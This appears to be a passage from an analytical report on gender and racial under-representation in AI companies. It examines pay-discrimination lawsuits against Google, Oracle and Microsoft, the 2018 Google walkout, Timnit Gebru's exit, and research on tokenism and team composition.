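| 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.1% |

On a salary of $150,000, these gaps range from about $3,200 to $22,500 a year. All three would be equally "significant", which only means that chance is a very unlikely explanation. The complaint puts the probability of a chance result at one in 100 million, but six standard deviations correspond to about one in 500 million. Neither figure shows how large the gap was or what caused it. Men might earn more because managers favoured them, or because more of them had a skill that the auditors did not measure.

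The reverse mistake, treating a statistically insignificant pay gap as no gap, is just as common. In a team of 10 women and 30 men, a gap of 4.7% would be only about 0.6 standard deviations, so a company could truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

### How the Google audit ended

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) asked Google for salary and job histories going back 15 years and contact details for 25,000 employees. Google refused, and the department sued. The case was about access to this data, and the judge never ruled on whether Google underpaid women.

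The case went badly for the department at first. On the day of Wipper's testimony, Herold told the Guardian that the investigation was not complete but that discrimination against women at Google was "quite extreme, even in this industry". Google asked the administrative law judge, Steven Berlin, to dismiss the complaint because of these remarks. Berlin refused but criticised Herold for the remarks, according to *OFCCP versus Google*, a post by Constangy, a law firm that represents employers.

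In July Berlin ordered Google to hand over some of the data, with contact details for up to 8,000 employees. The department's auditors attributed the pay gap to women negotiating lower starting salaries than men and never catching up, because Google based raises on existing pay. Courthouse News' *Google Must Turn Over Some Data in Gender-Bias Probe* reports that Berlin found no evidence that this was more than speculation. He noted that Google did not negotiate with new graduates, and raised other offers only for applicants who had a better competing offer or a higher current salary.

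In *Update on the Department of Labor Lawsuit* (2017), Eileen Naughton, who ran Google's personnel department, presented the ruling as support for the company and added that its own yearly analysis showed no gender pay gap. But Littler, another employers' law firm that welcomed the ruling, notes in *Administrative Law Judge Winnows OFCCP's Data Request* that it had nothing to do with the merits of the audit. Google's practice, as Berlin describes it, could also cause a gap. If a company raises its offer to match an applicant's current salary, a woman whose last employer underpaid her will start on less, however well she negotiates.

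The two sides settled in February 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Google LLC, US Department of Labor settlement resolves alleged pay, hiring discrimination*, Google paid about $1.35 million in back pay and interest to 2,565 women in engineering jobs. It paid another $1.23 million to 1,757 women and 1,219 Asian applicants it had not hired as software engineers, and set aside $1.25 million for pay adjustments over five years. Bloomberg Law's *Google Settles Hiring, Pay Bias Claims for 5,500 Workers* (2021) describes the women as "potentially" underpaid, because the department had not proved its allegations.

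The payments work out at about $530 for each woman engineer over a review period that, according to Keever (2021), ran for three years to August 2017. Such a small sum is very hard to reconcile with "quite extreme" discrimination. If the pay gap had really been six to seven standard deviations in a job category with 100 women, it would probably have amounted to thousands of dollars a year for each of them. The settlement covers only engineers at some of Google's sites, and the department may have accepted little to avoid a long trial. Still, the final terms suggest that the gap was much smaller than the department's lawyer had claimed in 2017, or that the department was much less confident of its case.

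### Ellis and the question of levels

In September 2017 three women who had worked at Google, Kelly Ellis, Holly Pease and Kelli Wisuri, sued on behalf of the company's female employees in California. Ellis's account in her complaint shows how a pay gap could arise even if a company paid everyone in the same job equally.

Ellis joined Google in 2010 as a software engineer, four years after graduating. Google asked what she had been earning and offered her the same base salary. It placed her at Level 3, the usual level for people straight out of university. A few weeks later it hired a man who had graduated in the same year as her for the same team, and placed him at Level 4, with a higher salary and more chance of bonuses and shares. Senior engineers told Ellis that she was at the wrong level. Google turned down her first application for promotion because she had not been there long enough.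 By the time she reached Level 4, the men who had started there were moving up to higher levels.

Ellis also says that Google first gave her "front-end" work, on the parts of software that users see, although her experience was in the "back-end" systems behind them. According to the complaint, back-end engineers earned more and were promoted faster, and almost all of those she saw were men. She resigned in 2014, citing a sexist culture. No court ruled on whether these claims were true.

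Suppose a company pays everyone at one job level $150,000 and everyone at the next $200,000. Of 100 women, 60 are at the lower level, compared with 40 of 100 men. Women then earn $170,000 on average and men $180,000, a gap of 5.6%. An auditor who compares all the women with all the men will report that gap, while one who compares people at the same level will report none. Whether the company has been unfair depends on why more of the women are at the lower level. If they have as much experience as the men above them, comparing people within levels misses the unfairness, but if they have less, there may be no problem.

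Unequal placement into job levels probably matters more to the shortage of women than unequal pay within a level, because it also affects who reaches senior jobs. A woman who starts one level too low and is promoted every two and a half years stays two and a half years behind for as long as she is at the company.

Google's best evidence came from its yearly pay review. In 2019 the company announced that it had raised the pay of 10,677 employees, including men it had underpaid, by a total of $9.7 million, or about $900 each. Slashdot's *Google Found it Paid Men Less Than Women For the Same Job*, which reposts a TechCrunch report, says that male software engineers at Level 4 had been earning less than women at that level. Google attributed the gap to managers giving the women more from discretionary funds. This is a counterexample to the view that managers with discretion will always favour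 men, and it comes from a large group of the kind of engineers that AI companies employ.

But the review compared people who were already in the same job at the same level. It would have compared Ellis with other Level 3 engineers, so it could not have detected the wrong she alleged. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, points out in *Google's Internal Audit Bucks the Narrative on Gender Pay Gap* that the size of a pay gap depends on what one compares. The American gender pay gap, for example, shrinks from about 20 cents on the dollar to between 3 and 5 cents after adjusting for education, hours, occupation and experience. This is a fair point, but employers partly decide people's occupation and level, so adjusting for these can hide some of the discrimination that the comparison was meant to find.

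Ellis and the other plaintiffs also disputed that pay was equal within levels. Their economist, David Neumark, estimated that Google paid women about $16,800 a year less than men in a similar situation. The plaintiffs said that women received lower salaries, smaller bonuses and less stock than men with the same job code and location, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Women suing Google over gender bias win class-action status* (2021). Google's expert reached the opposite conclusion from the company's pay data.

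The judge, Andrew Cheng, allowed the case to go ahead as a class action in May 2021, so the plaintiffs could represent every woman in a covered job. *Developments in Equal Pay Litigation 2026* (2026), by the employers' law firm Seyfarth, explains his reasoning. California law requires equal pay for "substantially similar" work, so people with the same job code could count as comparable even if they worked on different products. Experts for both sides had analysed the whole workforce at once, which suggested that a court could too, though Cheng did not decide which expert was right. He also treated the use of previous salaries as a single policy that might harm women as a group.

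Google settled *Ellis v. Google* in June 2022 for $118 million, covering about 15,500 women in 236 job titles, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs and Google Agree to $118 Million Settlement* (2022), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. An outside expert was to examine how Google assigns levels to new hires, and a labour economist was to check its pay reviews. The court gave final approval that October and awarded the lawyers $29.5 million of the total, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ellis v. Google*.

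### The salaries women ask for

The Labor Department may have been speculating when it suggested that women at Google start on lower pay because of how they negotiate, but there is good evidence of something similar among engineers in general. In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (2024), the economist Nina Roussille studied Hired.com, a recruitment website for engineering jobs. Candidates had to state the salary they wanted, and companies saw that number and the candidate's résumé before bidding. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, and companies bid 2.2% less for them. Final offers to women were 1.4% lower. The gaps in bids and final offers disappeared once Roussille accounted for what candidates had asked for.

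A change to the website in 2018 helped to rule out the possibility that women with lower salary expectations were weaker candidates in some way that résumés do not show. The site began to fill in the salary box for some candidates with the median bid for similar candidates, which they could edit. The gaps between men and women in salaries requested, bids and final offers all fell to zero, and women did not get fewer bids as a result.

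Roussille's study does not clearly support either explanation. The pay gap arose because women asked for lower salaries, which fits the pipeline explanation's account of women's confidence. But a better-designed form removed the gap, and companies controlled the form. The gap is also modest. At 2.9%, it comes to $5,800 a year on a $200,000 salary, which is unlikely to drive many people out of a profession.

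### Oracle and Microsoft

The Labor Department took Oracle, a large business software company, to trial over pay and lost. It audited Oracle in 2014 and sued in 2017, saying that women and minorities had lost $400 million in wages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Defeats Labor Department’s $400 Million Pay Bias Claims* (2020). The claims covered women in product development, information technology and support at Oracle's headquarters, and Asian and Black employees in product development, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Loses Oracle Case At Trial* (2020). The department also said that Oracle steered women into lower-paid jobs, a claim similar to the one Ellis made about Google.

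After a nine-day trial, the administrative law judge, Richard Clark, rejected the Labor Department's entire case against Oracle in September 2020. He wrote that the case was about "discrimination, not simply a disparity", as the HR Policy Association's *DOL Judge Rules No Systemic Bias* (2020) reports. The department's statisticians had left out factors that Oracle used to set pay, according to NT Lakis' *Pay Discrimination Ruling by ALJ in Oracle May Prompt OFCCP to Rethink*. Two engineers with equal degrees and experience may work on products that require very different skills, and a regression that omits those skills leaves the resulting pay difference unexplained.

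The department also had little evidence besides the statistics. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen* (2020), Leen announced that the department would not appeal and said that much of the ruling rested on the credibility of witnesses and a lack of supporting qualitative evidence. He thought that an appeal would probably fail and that the department had already stopped analysing pay in the way Clark rejected, HR Dive (2020) reports.

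This is the strongest result on the companies' side, because a judge heard both sides' evidence on the merits. It shows that the department failed to prove Oracle paid women unfairly, which does not quite establish that Oracle paid them fairly. Women at Oracle had more success with a private suit over pay. They won class status under California's equal pay law, and Oracle settled for $25 million in 2024. The California law makes it easier for plaintiffs to win, because once they show a pay gap for similar work, the employer has to justify it. According to Seyfarth, an employer relying on a factor other than sex must show that the factor is related to the job, is necessary for the business and does not itself come from a sex-based difference in pay.

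Katherine Moussouris, a security specialist, and two colleagues sued Microsoft in 2015 on behalf of more than 8,000 women in technical jobs, saying that the company underpaid and underpromoted them. In June 2018 a federal judge refused to let the women sue as a group in a class action. He relied on a 2011 Supreme Court decision that stopped 1.5 million women from suing Walmart together because no common policy connected the decisions of thousands of managers. An appeal court upheld the Microsoft ruling. West and colleagues, writing ten months after the judge's refusal, still describe the case as a class action.

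The refusal meant that each woman would have had to prove her own case, not that Microsoft treated women well. The legal test also makes lawsuits imperfect evidence of discrimination. Google set pay ranges centrally, so women could challenge a single system. A company that lets every manager decide is much harder to sue as a whole, even if its managers discriminate more.

The Microsoft case revealed company records that a survey would not have captured. Court documents showed that women in technical jobs made 238 internal complaints of discrimination or harassment between 2010 and 2016. Microsoft upheld only one of the 118 complaints about gender discrimination. Either nearly all of these women were mistaken or lacked proof, or the company's investigators set an almost impossible standard. Outsiders can't judge without reading the files, but it is easy to see why a woman at Microsoft might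 have thought that complaining was pointless.

### What a settlement is worth as evidence

Google's most recent pay settlements concern race. Ana Cantu, who identifies as Mexican and racially Indigenous, worked in its personnel and cloud departments for seven years. She sued in 2021, saying that she stayed at the same level while white and Asian colleagues received extra pay and promotions. Like Ellis, she blamed the use of previous salaries to set pay and level. Her lawyers also relied on a leaked spreadsheet of self-reported pay, according to Gunn Coble's *Google Pay Equity Class Action*. Like a voluntary survey, such a spreadsheet covers only people who chose to contribute, so it may not be representative.

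A judge gave preliminary approval to a $28 million settlement with Google in March 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it covers at least 6,632 Hispanic, Native American, Pacific Islander and other employees who worked in California between 2018 and 2024, and that Google continued to deny treating anyone differently. Google had wanted Black employees left out of the class, and Cantu's lawyers agreed, according to Legal Reader's *Google to Pay $28m to Settle Racial Bias and Discrimination Claim* (2025).

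| Settlement with Google | People covered | Payment | Average per person, before legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department, women engineers' pay, 2021 | 2,565 | $1.35 million | $530 |
| Labor Department, rejected applicants, 2021 | 2,976 | $1.23 million | $410 |
| Ellis, 2022 | 15,500 | $118 million | $7,600 |
| Cantu, 2025 | 6,632 | $28 million | $4,200 |

A settlement does not establish whether an employer broke the law, and its size is an unreliable guide to how badly the employer behaved, because each side weighs what a court might award against the chance of winning. The average payment in Ellis equals about five months of the pay gap that Neumark estimated. If the average woman in the class had worked at Google for three years, she would have lost about $50,000 by Neumark's estimate, and the settlement would cover 15% of that. The plaintiffs might have accepted this because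 Neumark was right but they had only about one chance in seven of proving it, or because they expected to win but thought the true gap was much smaller.

Google is an attractive target for lawsuits because it is rich, had government contracts, has many employees in a state with a strong equal pay law, and sets pay centrally. Its frequent appearance in these cases therefore does not show that it is worse than its competitors. Smaller AI companies may have worse records that nobody has examined.

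One source of such records ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 1965 order that barred government contractors from discriminating by race and sex and gave OFCCP the power to audit them for it.

### The Google walkout

In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive, Andy Rubin, after an employee accused him of sexual misconduct. Rubin denied the accusation. On 1 November about 20,000 people in more than 50 cities walked out of Google's offices in protest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then had about 94,000 employees, so roughly one in five took part. Whittaker helped organise the walkout, so the account of it in *Discriminating Systems* comes partly from a participant.

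The organisers first planned a women's march. They soon widened it to include race, class and sexuality, and to the temporary and contract staff who lacked the benefits and job security of Google's own employees. They made five demands:

1. an end to forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination cases;
2. a commitment to equal pay and opportunity;
3. a public report on sexual harassment;
4. a clear, uniform process for reporting sexual misconduct;
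5. a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board.

By April 2019, according to West and colleagues, Google had met only part of the walkout's first demand, by ending forced arbitration for its full-time workers. It had also promised better pay and benefits to some contract staff. A week after the walkout, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised more detail about harassment investigations and their outcomes. Employees did not get a seat on the board.

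The protest is good evidence that many people at Google were angry about how the company handled harassment, but weaker evidence of how common harassment was, because people may walk out in sympathy with colleagues or in disgust at a single payment. Pichai told staff that Google had dismissed 48 people for sexual harassment in two years, or about 24 a year, and had paid none of them to leave. Thirteen were senior managers or above. If just 1% of the workforce had experienced harassment in a year, there would have been about 940 victims, and the dismissals would reflect only a small part of the problem.

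Whittaker and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, said in 2019 that Google had retaliated against them. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would lose half her team, and Whittaker said she had been told she would have to give up her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating. Both women left that year.

Employees at Microsoft used a similar tactic in 2019. Dozens of women described on an email thread how managers had passed them over for promotion or colleagues had harassed them, and employees then questioned the chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a company meeting. Microsoft agreed to publish statistics on the complaints it received and the violations it found. Few employers have agreed to anything close to what West and colleagues recommend, and Microsoft did so only after a public protest.

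### How forced arbitration hides complaints

The walkout's first demand concerned a clause in many American employment contracts. New employees agree in advance to take any dispute with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employee who later says her manager harassed her cannot take the case to a jury. The arbitrator hears it in private, and the losing side has very little right of appeal. Many of these clauses also stop employees from bringing a case together, a restriction the Supreme Court upheld in 2018. By then, more than half of American private-sector workers without a union had signed an arbitration clause, according to the labour scholar Alexander Colvin.

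Lawsuits create public records, which are the only reason outsiders know the level at which Google hired Ellis, or that Microsoft upheld one complaint in 118. Arbitration usually produces no such record. It can also keep people from complaining, because lawyers have little reason to take a small claim that cannot be combined with others. In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund compared the number of arbitrations with the number of court cases that similar employees bring. She estimated that fewer than 2% of the disputes one would expect from workers with mandatory arbitration clauses reach an arbitrator.

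Defenders of arbitration say that it is quicker and cheaper than court, which can help an employee who cannot afford a long case. That may be true for the employees who use it, but Estlund's estimate suggests that very few do. Arbitration clauses also affect people on both sides of the argument about diversity. James Damore's suit accusing Google of discriminating against conservative white men moved from court into arbitration too.

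In 2022, Congress changed the law so that people who allege sexual harassment or assault can go to court even if their contract requires arbitration. The change does not generally cover disputes about pay, promotion or race. A woman at an AI company whose contract has an arbitration clause can therefore sue over a manager who gropes her, but may still have to arbitrate if he pays her less than the men on her team. As a result, court cases after 2022 will probably make harassment look more common, relative to unfair pay, than earlier cases did.

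### Recruiting at historically Black colleges

April Curley's complaint about Google bears on the pipeline explanation because her job was to find the candidates companies say they cannot find. Google hired her in 2014 to recruit at historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded mainly to educate Black Americans when most other colleges excluded them. She says Google had never before hired a graduate of these schools straight into a main technical job, and that she brought in more than 300 Black and other minority students. She also says colleagues rejected strong candidates because of where they had studied, and that a manager described her Baltimore accent as a disability.

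Google dismissed Curley in 2020. The company disputed her account of the dismissal and said that it had a team dedicated to historically Black colleges and had hired graduates from 19 of them in 2019. In 2021 the Washington Post reported, from interviews with current and former employees, that Google's recruiters had for years ranked universities to decide where to spend their time and money, and that the ranking did not include historically Black colleges.

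In 2022 Curley sued Google, alleging a pattern of discrimination against Black employees in hiring, level, pay and promotion. Other Black employees joined the case. In May 2025 Google agreed to settle for $50 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers more than 4,000 people in California and New York. It averages about $12,000 per person before legal costs, well above the average for the women in Ellis.

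If Curley is right, Google helped create the shortage of Black candidates that it could then cite. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 people graduate with suitable degrees, 80 of them are Black, and a fifth of those 80 studied at historically Black colleges. A company that ignores these colleges loses 16 Black candidates, and the Black share of its pool falls from 8% to about 6.5%. The company could easily avoid this loss, but better recruiting could not close the remaining gap between 8% and Black people's share of the population, about 13%.

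### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru, whom *Discriminating Systems* quotes on the scarcity of Black people in AI, later co-led Google's AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of very large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. She and her co-authors wrote that such models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from their training text.

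Gebru and Google agree on much of what happened. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if Google refused, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, these changed nothing. Google then told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

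Gebru says that she had not resigned, only offered to discuss a leaving date, and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the company had only accepted her decision to leave. He said that the paper ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that she had submitted it for approval a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Members of her team answered that Google regularly approved papers at shorter notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that her departure had led some staff to doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. The company did not publish its findings.

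These documents cannot show whether Gebru's race or gender affected how Google treated her. A white man who had made the same demands might also have lost his job, and there is no comparable case to check. The imbalance of power is much clearer. Researchers build their careers on publications, and Google could decide which of hers appeared under its name, keep its reasons from her and end her employment within a day. It could do this to any of its researchers, but those whose work criticises its main products are more likely to need permission to publish something it dislikes.

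In a study of attrition, Gebru would count as a loss to Google but not to AI, because she founded a research institute a year later. Samy Bengio, the senior manager who had supported her team, also resigned in 2021 and went to work on AI at Apple.

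## Tokenism in theory and experiment

West and colleagues say less about tokenism than about any other cause of the shortage. The word has two meanings, and Zimmer (1988), in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, finds both in the sociology of the 1970s. A token may be someone who is qualified to join a group but is so unlike its other members that they never fully accept her, or someone an organisation appoints to show that it does not discriminate. One person can be a token in both senses, but the remedies differ. An isolated engineer might do better with more colleagues like her, whereas a company that appoints women for show may already have as many as it wants.

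### Kanter's saleswomen

The theory of isolation comes from the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied a large American company in the 1970s under the pseudonym "Indsco". The company had recently begun to move women into sales and management. Its sales force had 20 women among about 300 people, according to *Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006), a later test of the theory. *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (Kanter, 1977) sorted groups into four types by their proportions. The examples below use the LinkedIn figures for American AI jobs and for top posts at AI companies.

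| Type of group | Approximate ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100:0 | A team with no women |
| Skewed | Up to 85:15 | Top AI posts at AI companies (87:13) |
| Tilted | Around 65:35 | All new AI hires (74:26) |
| Balanced | 60:40 to 50:50 | New data annotators (about 50:50) |

New members of technical staff, at 82:18, fall just outside the skewed type. Kanter called the minority in a skewed group "tokens" and the majority "dominants", and argued that tokens face three difficulties.

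The first is visibility. A lone woman in a team of twenty attracts more attention than any one of the men, so she feels more pressure to perform. Kanter saw women respond by overachieving or by underachieving, and either could hold back their careers. In an extreme case, Timnit Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, among 8,500 at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, or about one in 1,400. If she had met 100 other people there at random, she would have had about a 6% chance of meeting any of the other five, while most of the 100 would probably have remembered her. She was relying on sight and may have missed some people, but if Black people had attended in proportion to their 2.4% share of American AI doctorates, there would have been about 200 of them. A Tesla worker similarly described a smaller group with more men named Matt than women.

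Dominants also exaggerate the differences between themselves and the token. Kanter found that a token could either accept being an outsider and miss the informal conversations that help people advance, or try to become an insider and usually lose the support of other tokens. West and colleagues cite a former Facebook employee's account that campus security treated Black staff aggressively and managers discouraged them from joining the company's internal groups for Black employees. By this account, the guards were treating colleagues as outsiders, and the managers were asking them to give up one another's support. Respondents from racial minorities in the survey of AI professionals also reported being treated as foreigners in their own country.

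Finally, dominants fit the token into a stereotype they already hold. Kanter described four roles that the men at Indsco assigned to women: the mother, who listens to their troubles; the pet, who cheers them on; the seductress; and the "iron maiden", whom they consider cold because she refuses the other three. At the recruiting sessions Wynn and Correll observed, some companies put women in similar roles, as "lovely ladies" or as the people who set up the food. Each role limits promotion, because colleagues don't think of the women in it as future leaders.

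These examples show what the three effects would look like in technology, but they cannot show that rarity causes them. The men who said "lovely ladies" might have said the same in a company that was half women. Kanter attributed the effects to "rarity and scarcity, rather than femaleness per se". She therefore expected a lone man among women to have the same experience, and recommended hiring enough women to change the proportions.

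Kanter's own evidence could not establish this, because women were rare in every senior group she observed and she had no balanced groups for comparison. She also cited an experiment in which people watched films of group discussions. They paid more attention to a lone Black man among white men than to any of the white men, but equal attention to Black and white men in an integrated group. That supports the idea that tokens are more visible. But the researchers made no film of a lone white man among Black men, so the experiment cannot show whether people notice anyone who is rare or particularly notice a Black man in a white group.

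### Men among women

The experience of men in women's occupations contradicts much of Kanter's theory. According to Zimmer, men made up 15% of American elementary school teachers in the 1970s, which made them tokens by Kanter's ratio, but 79% of principals. If all the principals were drawn from these teachers, a man was about 21 times as likely as a woman to become one. In librarianship, which was 81% female, men became head librarians more often than women and at a younger age. Men were only 1% of nurses but were heavily overrepresented among nursing directors.

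The sociologist Christine Williams named this pattern the "glass escalator" in 1992. Favouritism probably explains only part of it, since many women of that generation interrupted their careers to raise children. Still, the men's visibility does not seem to have hurt them. One male nurse said that doctors singled him out as the most competent nurse and told him about patients who were not his. Among male social workers, only a tenth reported problems with female colleagues. Their most common difficulty was with men outside work who thought the job was an odd choice.

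Zimmer concludes that Kanter left out sexism. Being noticed helps people who are expected to be competent and harms people who are expected to fail, so the effect of visibility depends on the group's status. The psychologist Janice Yoder reached a similar conclusion in a 1991 review, finding Kanter's effects only among women in occupations considered unsuitable for women. Interviews with 117 people in the leveraged buyout industry, where investors buy companies largely with borrowed money, indicate that status also depends on the local culture. Women and Black men were both rare there but had different experiences, partly because Black men could more easily join in the industry's talk about sport. In computing, the geek culture that put women off in Cheryan and colleagues' experiments may work in the same way.

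The disagreement matters for policy because hiring more women should help if rarity is the problem but might make things worse if status is, since men who felt no threat from one woman may resist ten. Zimmer cites several studies that point to status as the problem. Women managers reported more opposition from men in the more gender-balanced of two companies, and harassment of women in the car industry became more frequent and severe as their numbers approached men's.

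These studies compared a few workplaces around 1980. Folke and Rickne's much larger Swedish study found that women were harassed less often where they made up more of the staff. The same was true of men, which partly supports Kanter. It seems that being in the minority exposes both sexes to mistreatment, but that men in the minority more often get promoted anyway.

### Changing the proportions

Comparing existing groups is a poor way to isolate the effect of numbers. In a 1978 study that Zimmer describes, women got lower grades than men at a law school with 20% women but not at one with 33%. The school with fewer women was also more prestigious, so the difference could have come from its standards, its teaching or its students.

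Dasgupta, Scircle and Hunsinger (2015), in *Female peers in small work groups enhance women's motivation, verbal participation*, avoided this problem by assigning women to groups at random. They paid 120 women studying engineering $20 each to solve engineering problems in teams of four. Each participant's three teammates were actually research assistants following a script. She was either the only woman on the team, one of two women or one of three. Before the 15-minute task, participants rated how threatened and how eager they felt. Afterwards the assistants rated how actively each participant took part.

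| Measure | One woman of four | Two women | Three women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about the task, divided by eagerness | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Active participation, as rated by teammates | 4.85 | 4.74 | 5.36 |
| Feeling that her sex stood out in a bad way | 1.90 | 1.51 | 1.46 |

Women who were alone among men were more anxious than women in the other groups, but only in their first year of university. Women in later years were equally calm in every group. Women participated more only when they were in the majority, and those in evenly split groups participated no more than lone women did. The difference between groups in how much women felt their sex stood out, the closest measure of Kanter's visibility, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

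Because the script had the men behave the same way in every group, the experiment isolates the effect of the group's gender ratio. Lone first-year women were anxious even though nobody had done anything to them. But the script also excluded anything real male classmates might have said. The experiment had no male participants, so it cannot show whether a lone man in a nursing class would feel the same.

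Being the only woman in a group, however, lowered confidence and interest in an engineering career only among women who strongly associated engineering with men, as measured by how quickly they sorted words in a test. The group's makeup did not change how much women liked engineering or identified with it. The study shows that proportions affect how some women feel and behave over 15 minutes, but it does not show that they affect who becomes an engineer.

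A university could use the result without admitting more women. In a class of 100 with 15 women, spreading the women evenly over 25 teams of four would make each the only woman on her team. Grouping them in threes would give all 15 a female majority, but the other 20 teams would have no women, and the men on them would get no practice working with women.

Longer studies of real groups disagree with one another. A field study cited by Dasgupta and colleagues found that the proportion of women in engineering project teams made no difference to how women behaved, but the instructors had chosen the teams and may have separated or grouped particular students. Hewstone and colleagues tested Kanter's three effects among women and men in universities and found that proportions had little influence. The women in the minority exaggerated sex differences more than the men did, although Kanter had expected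 this mainly of the majority.

The economists Ulf Zölitz and Jan Feld studied a Dutch business school that assigned students to teaching groups at random. They found that women with more female classmates became less likely to choose male-dominated specialisms and more likely to choose female-dominated ones, the opposite of the effect Kanter's remedy relies on. The women may have followed their friends, or they may have felt freer to choose what they preferred.

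The best evidence for Kanter's theory comes from doctoral programmes in science and engineering at public universities in Ohio. Economists compared successive intakes to the same programme, where the share of women varied from year to year largely by chance. Women who entered with no other woman in their year were about 12 percentage points less likely than the men to finish within six years. The gap narrowed as the share of women rose, mainly because fewer women dropped out in the first year. Dasgupta and colleagues had also found anxiety at that stage. Finishing a doctorate is a far more important outcome than mood over a quarter of an hour, and science and engineering are closer to AI than business studies is.

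### Black women on white teams

Only seven of the 120 women in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment were Black, too few to analyse separately. Linos, Mobasseri and Roussille (2023), in *Intersectional Peer Effects at Work*, studied 9,037 people whom a large American professional services firm hired into junior jobs between 2014 and 2020. About 2.3% of them, or roughly 200, were Black women. The firm is not a technology company, but like many AI companies it pays high salaries, accepts few applicants and organises work in project teams.

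A personnel manager assigns new recruits there to their first projects, mainly to avoid idle staff. The firm's managers told the researchers that they considered only the recruit's city and department, so within an office, chance largely decided how many white colleagues a recruit had in the first three months. Linos and colleagues checked this by testing whether recruits' race, sex, age and education predicted the makeup of their teams. With one exception, concerning Asian women, they did not.

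Black women left more often if their first teams were whiter. Each additional percentage point of white colleagues raised their chance of leaving within two years by 0.76 points and lowered their chance of on-time promotion by 0.55 points. Linos and colleagues report a 15.8-point rise in leaving for a one-standard-deviation increase (20.8 points) in a team's white share. But teams differ partly because offices recruit from different populations. Within an office, the standard deviation was 14 points, which implies a rise in leaving of about 11 points. That is still large compared with the 17.5% of white women who left within two years.

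No other group showed a significant effect, including Black men (2.4% of recruits), Hispanic women (3.1%) and Hispanic men (3.9%). If rarity alone caused the effect, these groups should have shown it too. Linos and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only recruits who had at least one Black colleague on their first team. The result held, and they concluded that "tokenism is not driving the results."

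That conclusion holds for being the only one on a team, but it goes a little too far as a claim about Kanter's theory. The median team had 24 people besides the recruit, so a Black woman with one Black colleague on such a team would be one of two among 25, or 8%, well below Kanter's 15%. The comparison with equally rare groups is a stronger argument against rarity as the explanation. It suggests that proportions matter for people with the lowest status in the group, which combines Kanter's view with Zimmer's.

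The firm's records suggest how the damage happened. Black women who had started on whiter teams were later more likely to receive a low performance rating and billed fewer hours to clients, both of which predict leaving among all employees. The firm did not formally give Black women fewer or less important projects, so a head count or a check of project assignments would have missed the problem. The records cannot show whether evaluators rated the women unfairly or whether a bad start had hurt their work. They also do not distinguish resignations from dismissals.

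### Boards that stop at two women

Appointment for show is harder to detect, because no company admits to it and a woman appointed for show may be excellent at the job. In *Diversity Thresholds*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of it in how many women companies had. They reasoned that a company under public scrutiny looks at how many women its peers have, aims for the same number and then stops trying, much as students become less likely to retake a university entrance test once they pass a round-number score.

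Chang and colleagues tested this on the 2013 boards of 1,441 large American companies. These boards had 1.36 women on average, so a company that wanted to look no worse than its peers would need two. In a computer simulation, they shuffled the actual directors among the seats 10,000 times, keeping every board the same size, to estimate how many boards would have two women if sex played no part in who sat where. The real number was 12% higher. Among the 500 largest companies, which get far more press attention, it was 45% higher, and boards with no women were 45% rarer than expected by chance. Chang and colleagues called the pattern "twokenism".

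The 12% excess of boards with exactly two women is a difference of about three percentage points. Women held 15% of the seats, and the typical board had nine. Chance alone would put exactly two women on about 26% of boards of that size, so a 12% excess means about 29%. The change over time is stronger evidence, because a fixed shortage of qualified women would not make the cluster move with the average. In 2002 and 2003, when the average was below one woman per board, more boards than chance predicts had exactly one. From 2005, when the average was above one, more boards than chance predicts had exactly two. Chang and colleagues also found that boards became abruptly less likely to appoint a woman once they had two. They found the same pattern in an online experiment where they set the number of women on a hypothetical board at random and held the supply of candidates constant.

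This is good evidence that companies manage the number of women on their boards for appearance's sake, but it does not show that those women lack influence. Two women on a board of nine make up 22%, which is above Kanter's threshold, so a company can appoint women for show and still leave them less isolated than a lone woman would be.

Attention also affects which groups benefit. Of 98 newspaper articles about board diversity in 2013, 97% mentioned gender and 18% mentioned race or ethnicity. Black people made up 3.7% of directors and Hispanic people 1.7%. This fits West and colleagues' warning about targets that cover only women.

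### Isolation and display in AI

No experiment has varied the makeup of teams at an AI company, so any conclusion about AI has to be inferred from studies of engineering students, doctoral programmes and other professions. The evidence for isolation is considerably stronger than the evidence for display.

Whether people in AI are isolated depends on the makeup of their team as well as their company. Suppose a company randomly assigns its staff to teams of eight, and 18% of the staff are women, the same share as among new members of technical staff. About a quarter of the women would be the only woman on their team. If 3% of the staff were Black, the figure in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's analysis of Silicon Valley firms, about four fifths of the Black employees would be the only Black person on their team. A Black woman would almost always be the only Black woman on hers.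 Black employees are therefore in the situation Kanter described much more often than women are, and Linos and colleagues' results suggest that Black women are harmed most by it.

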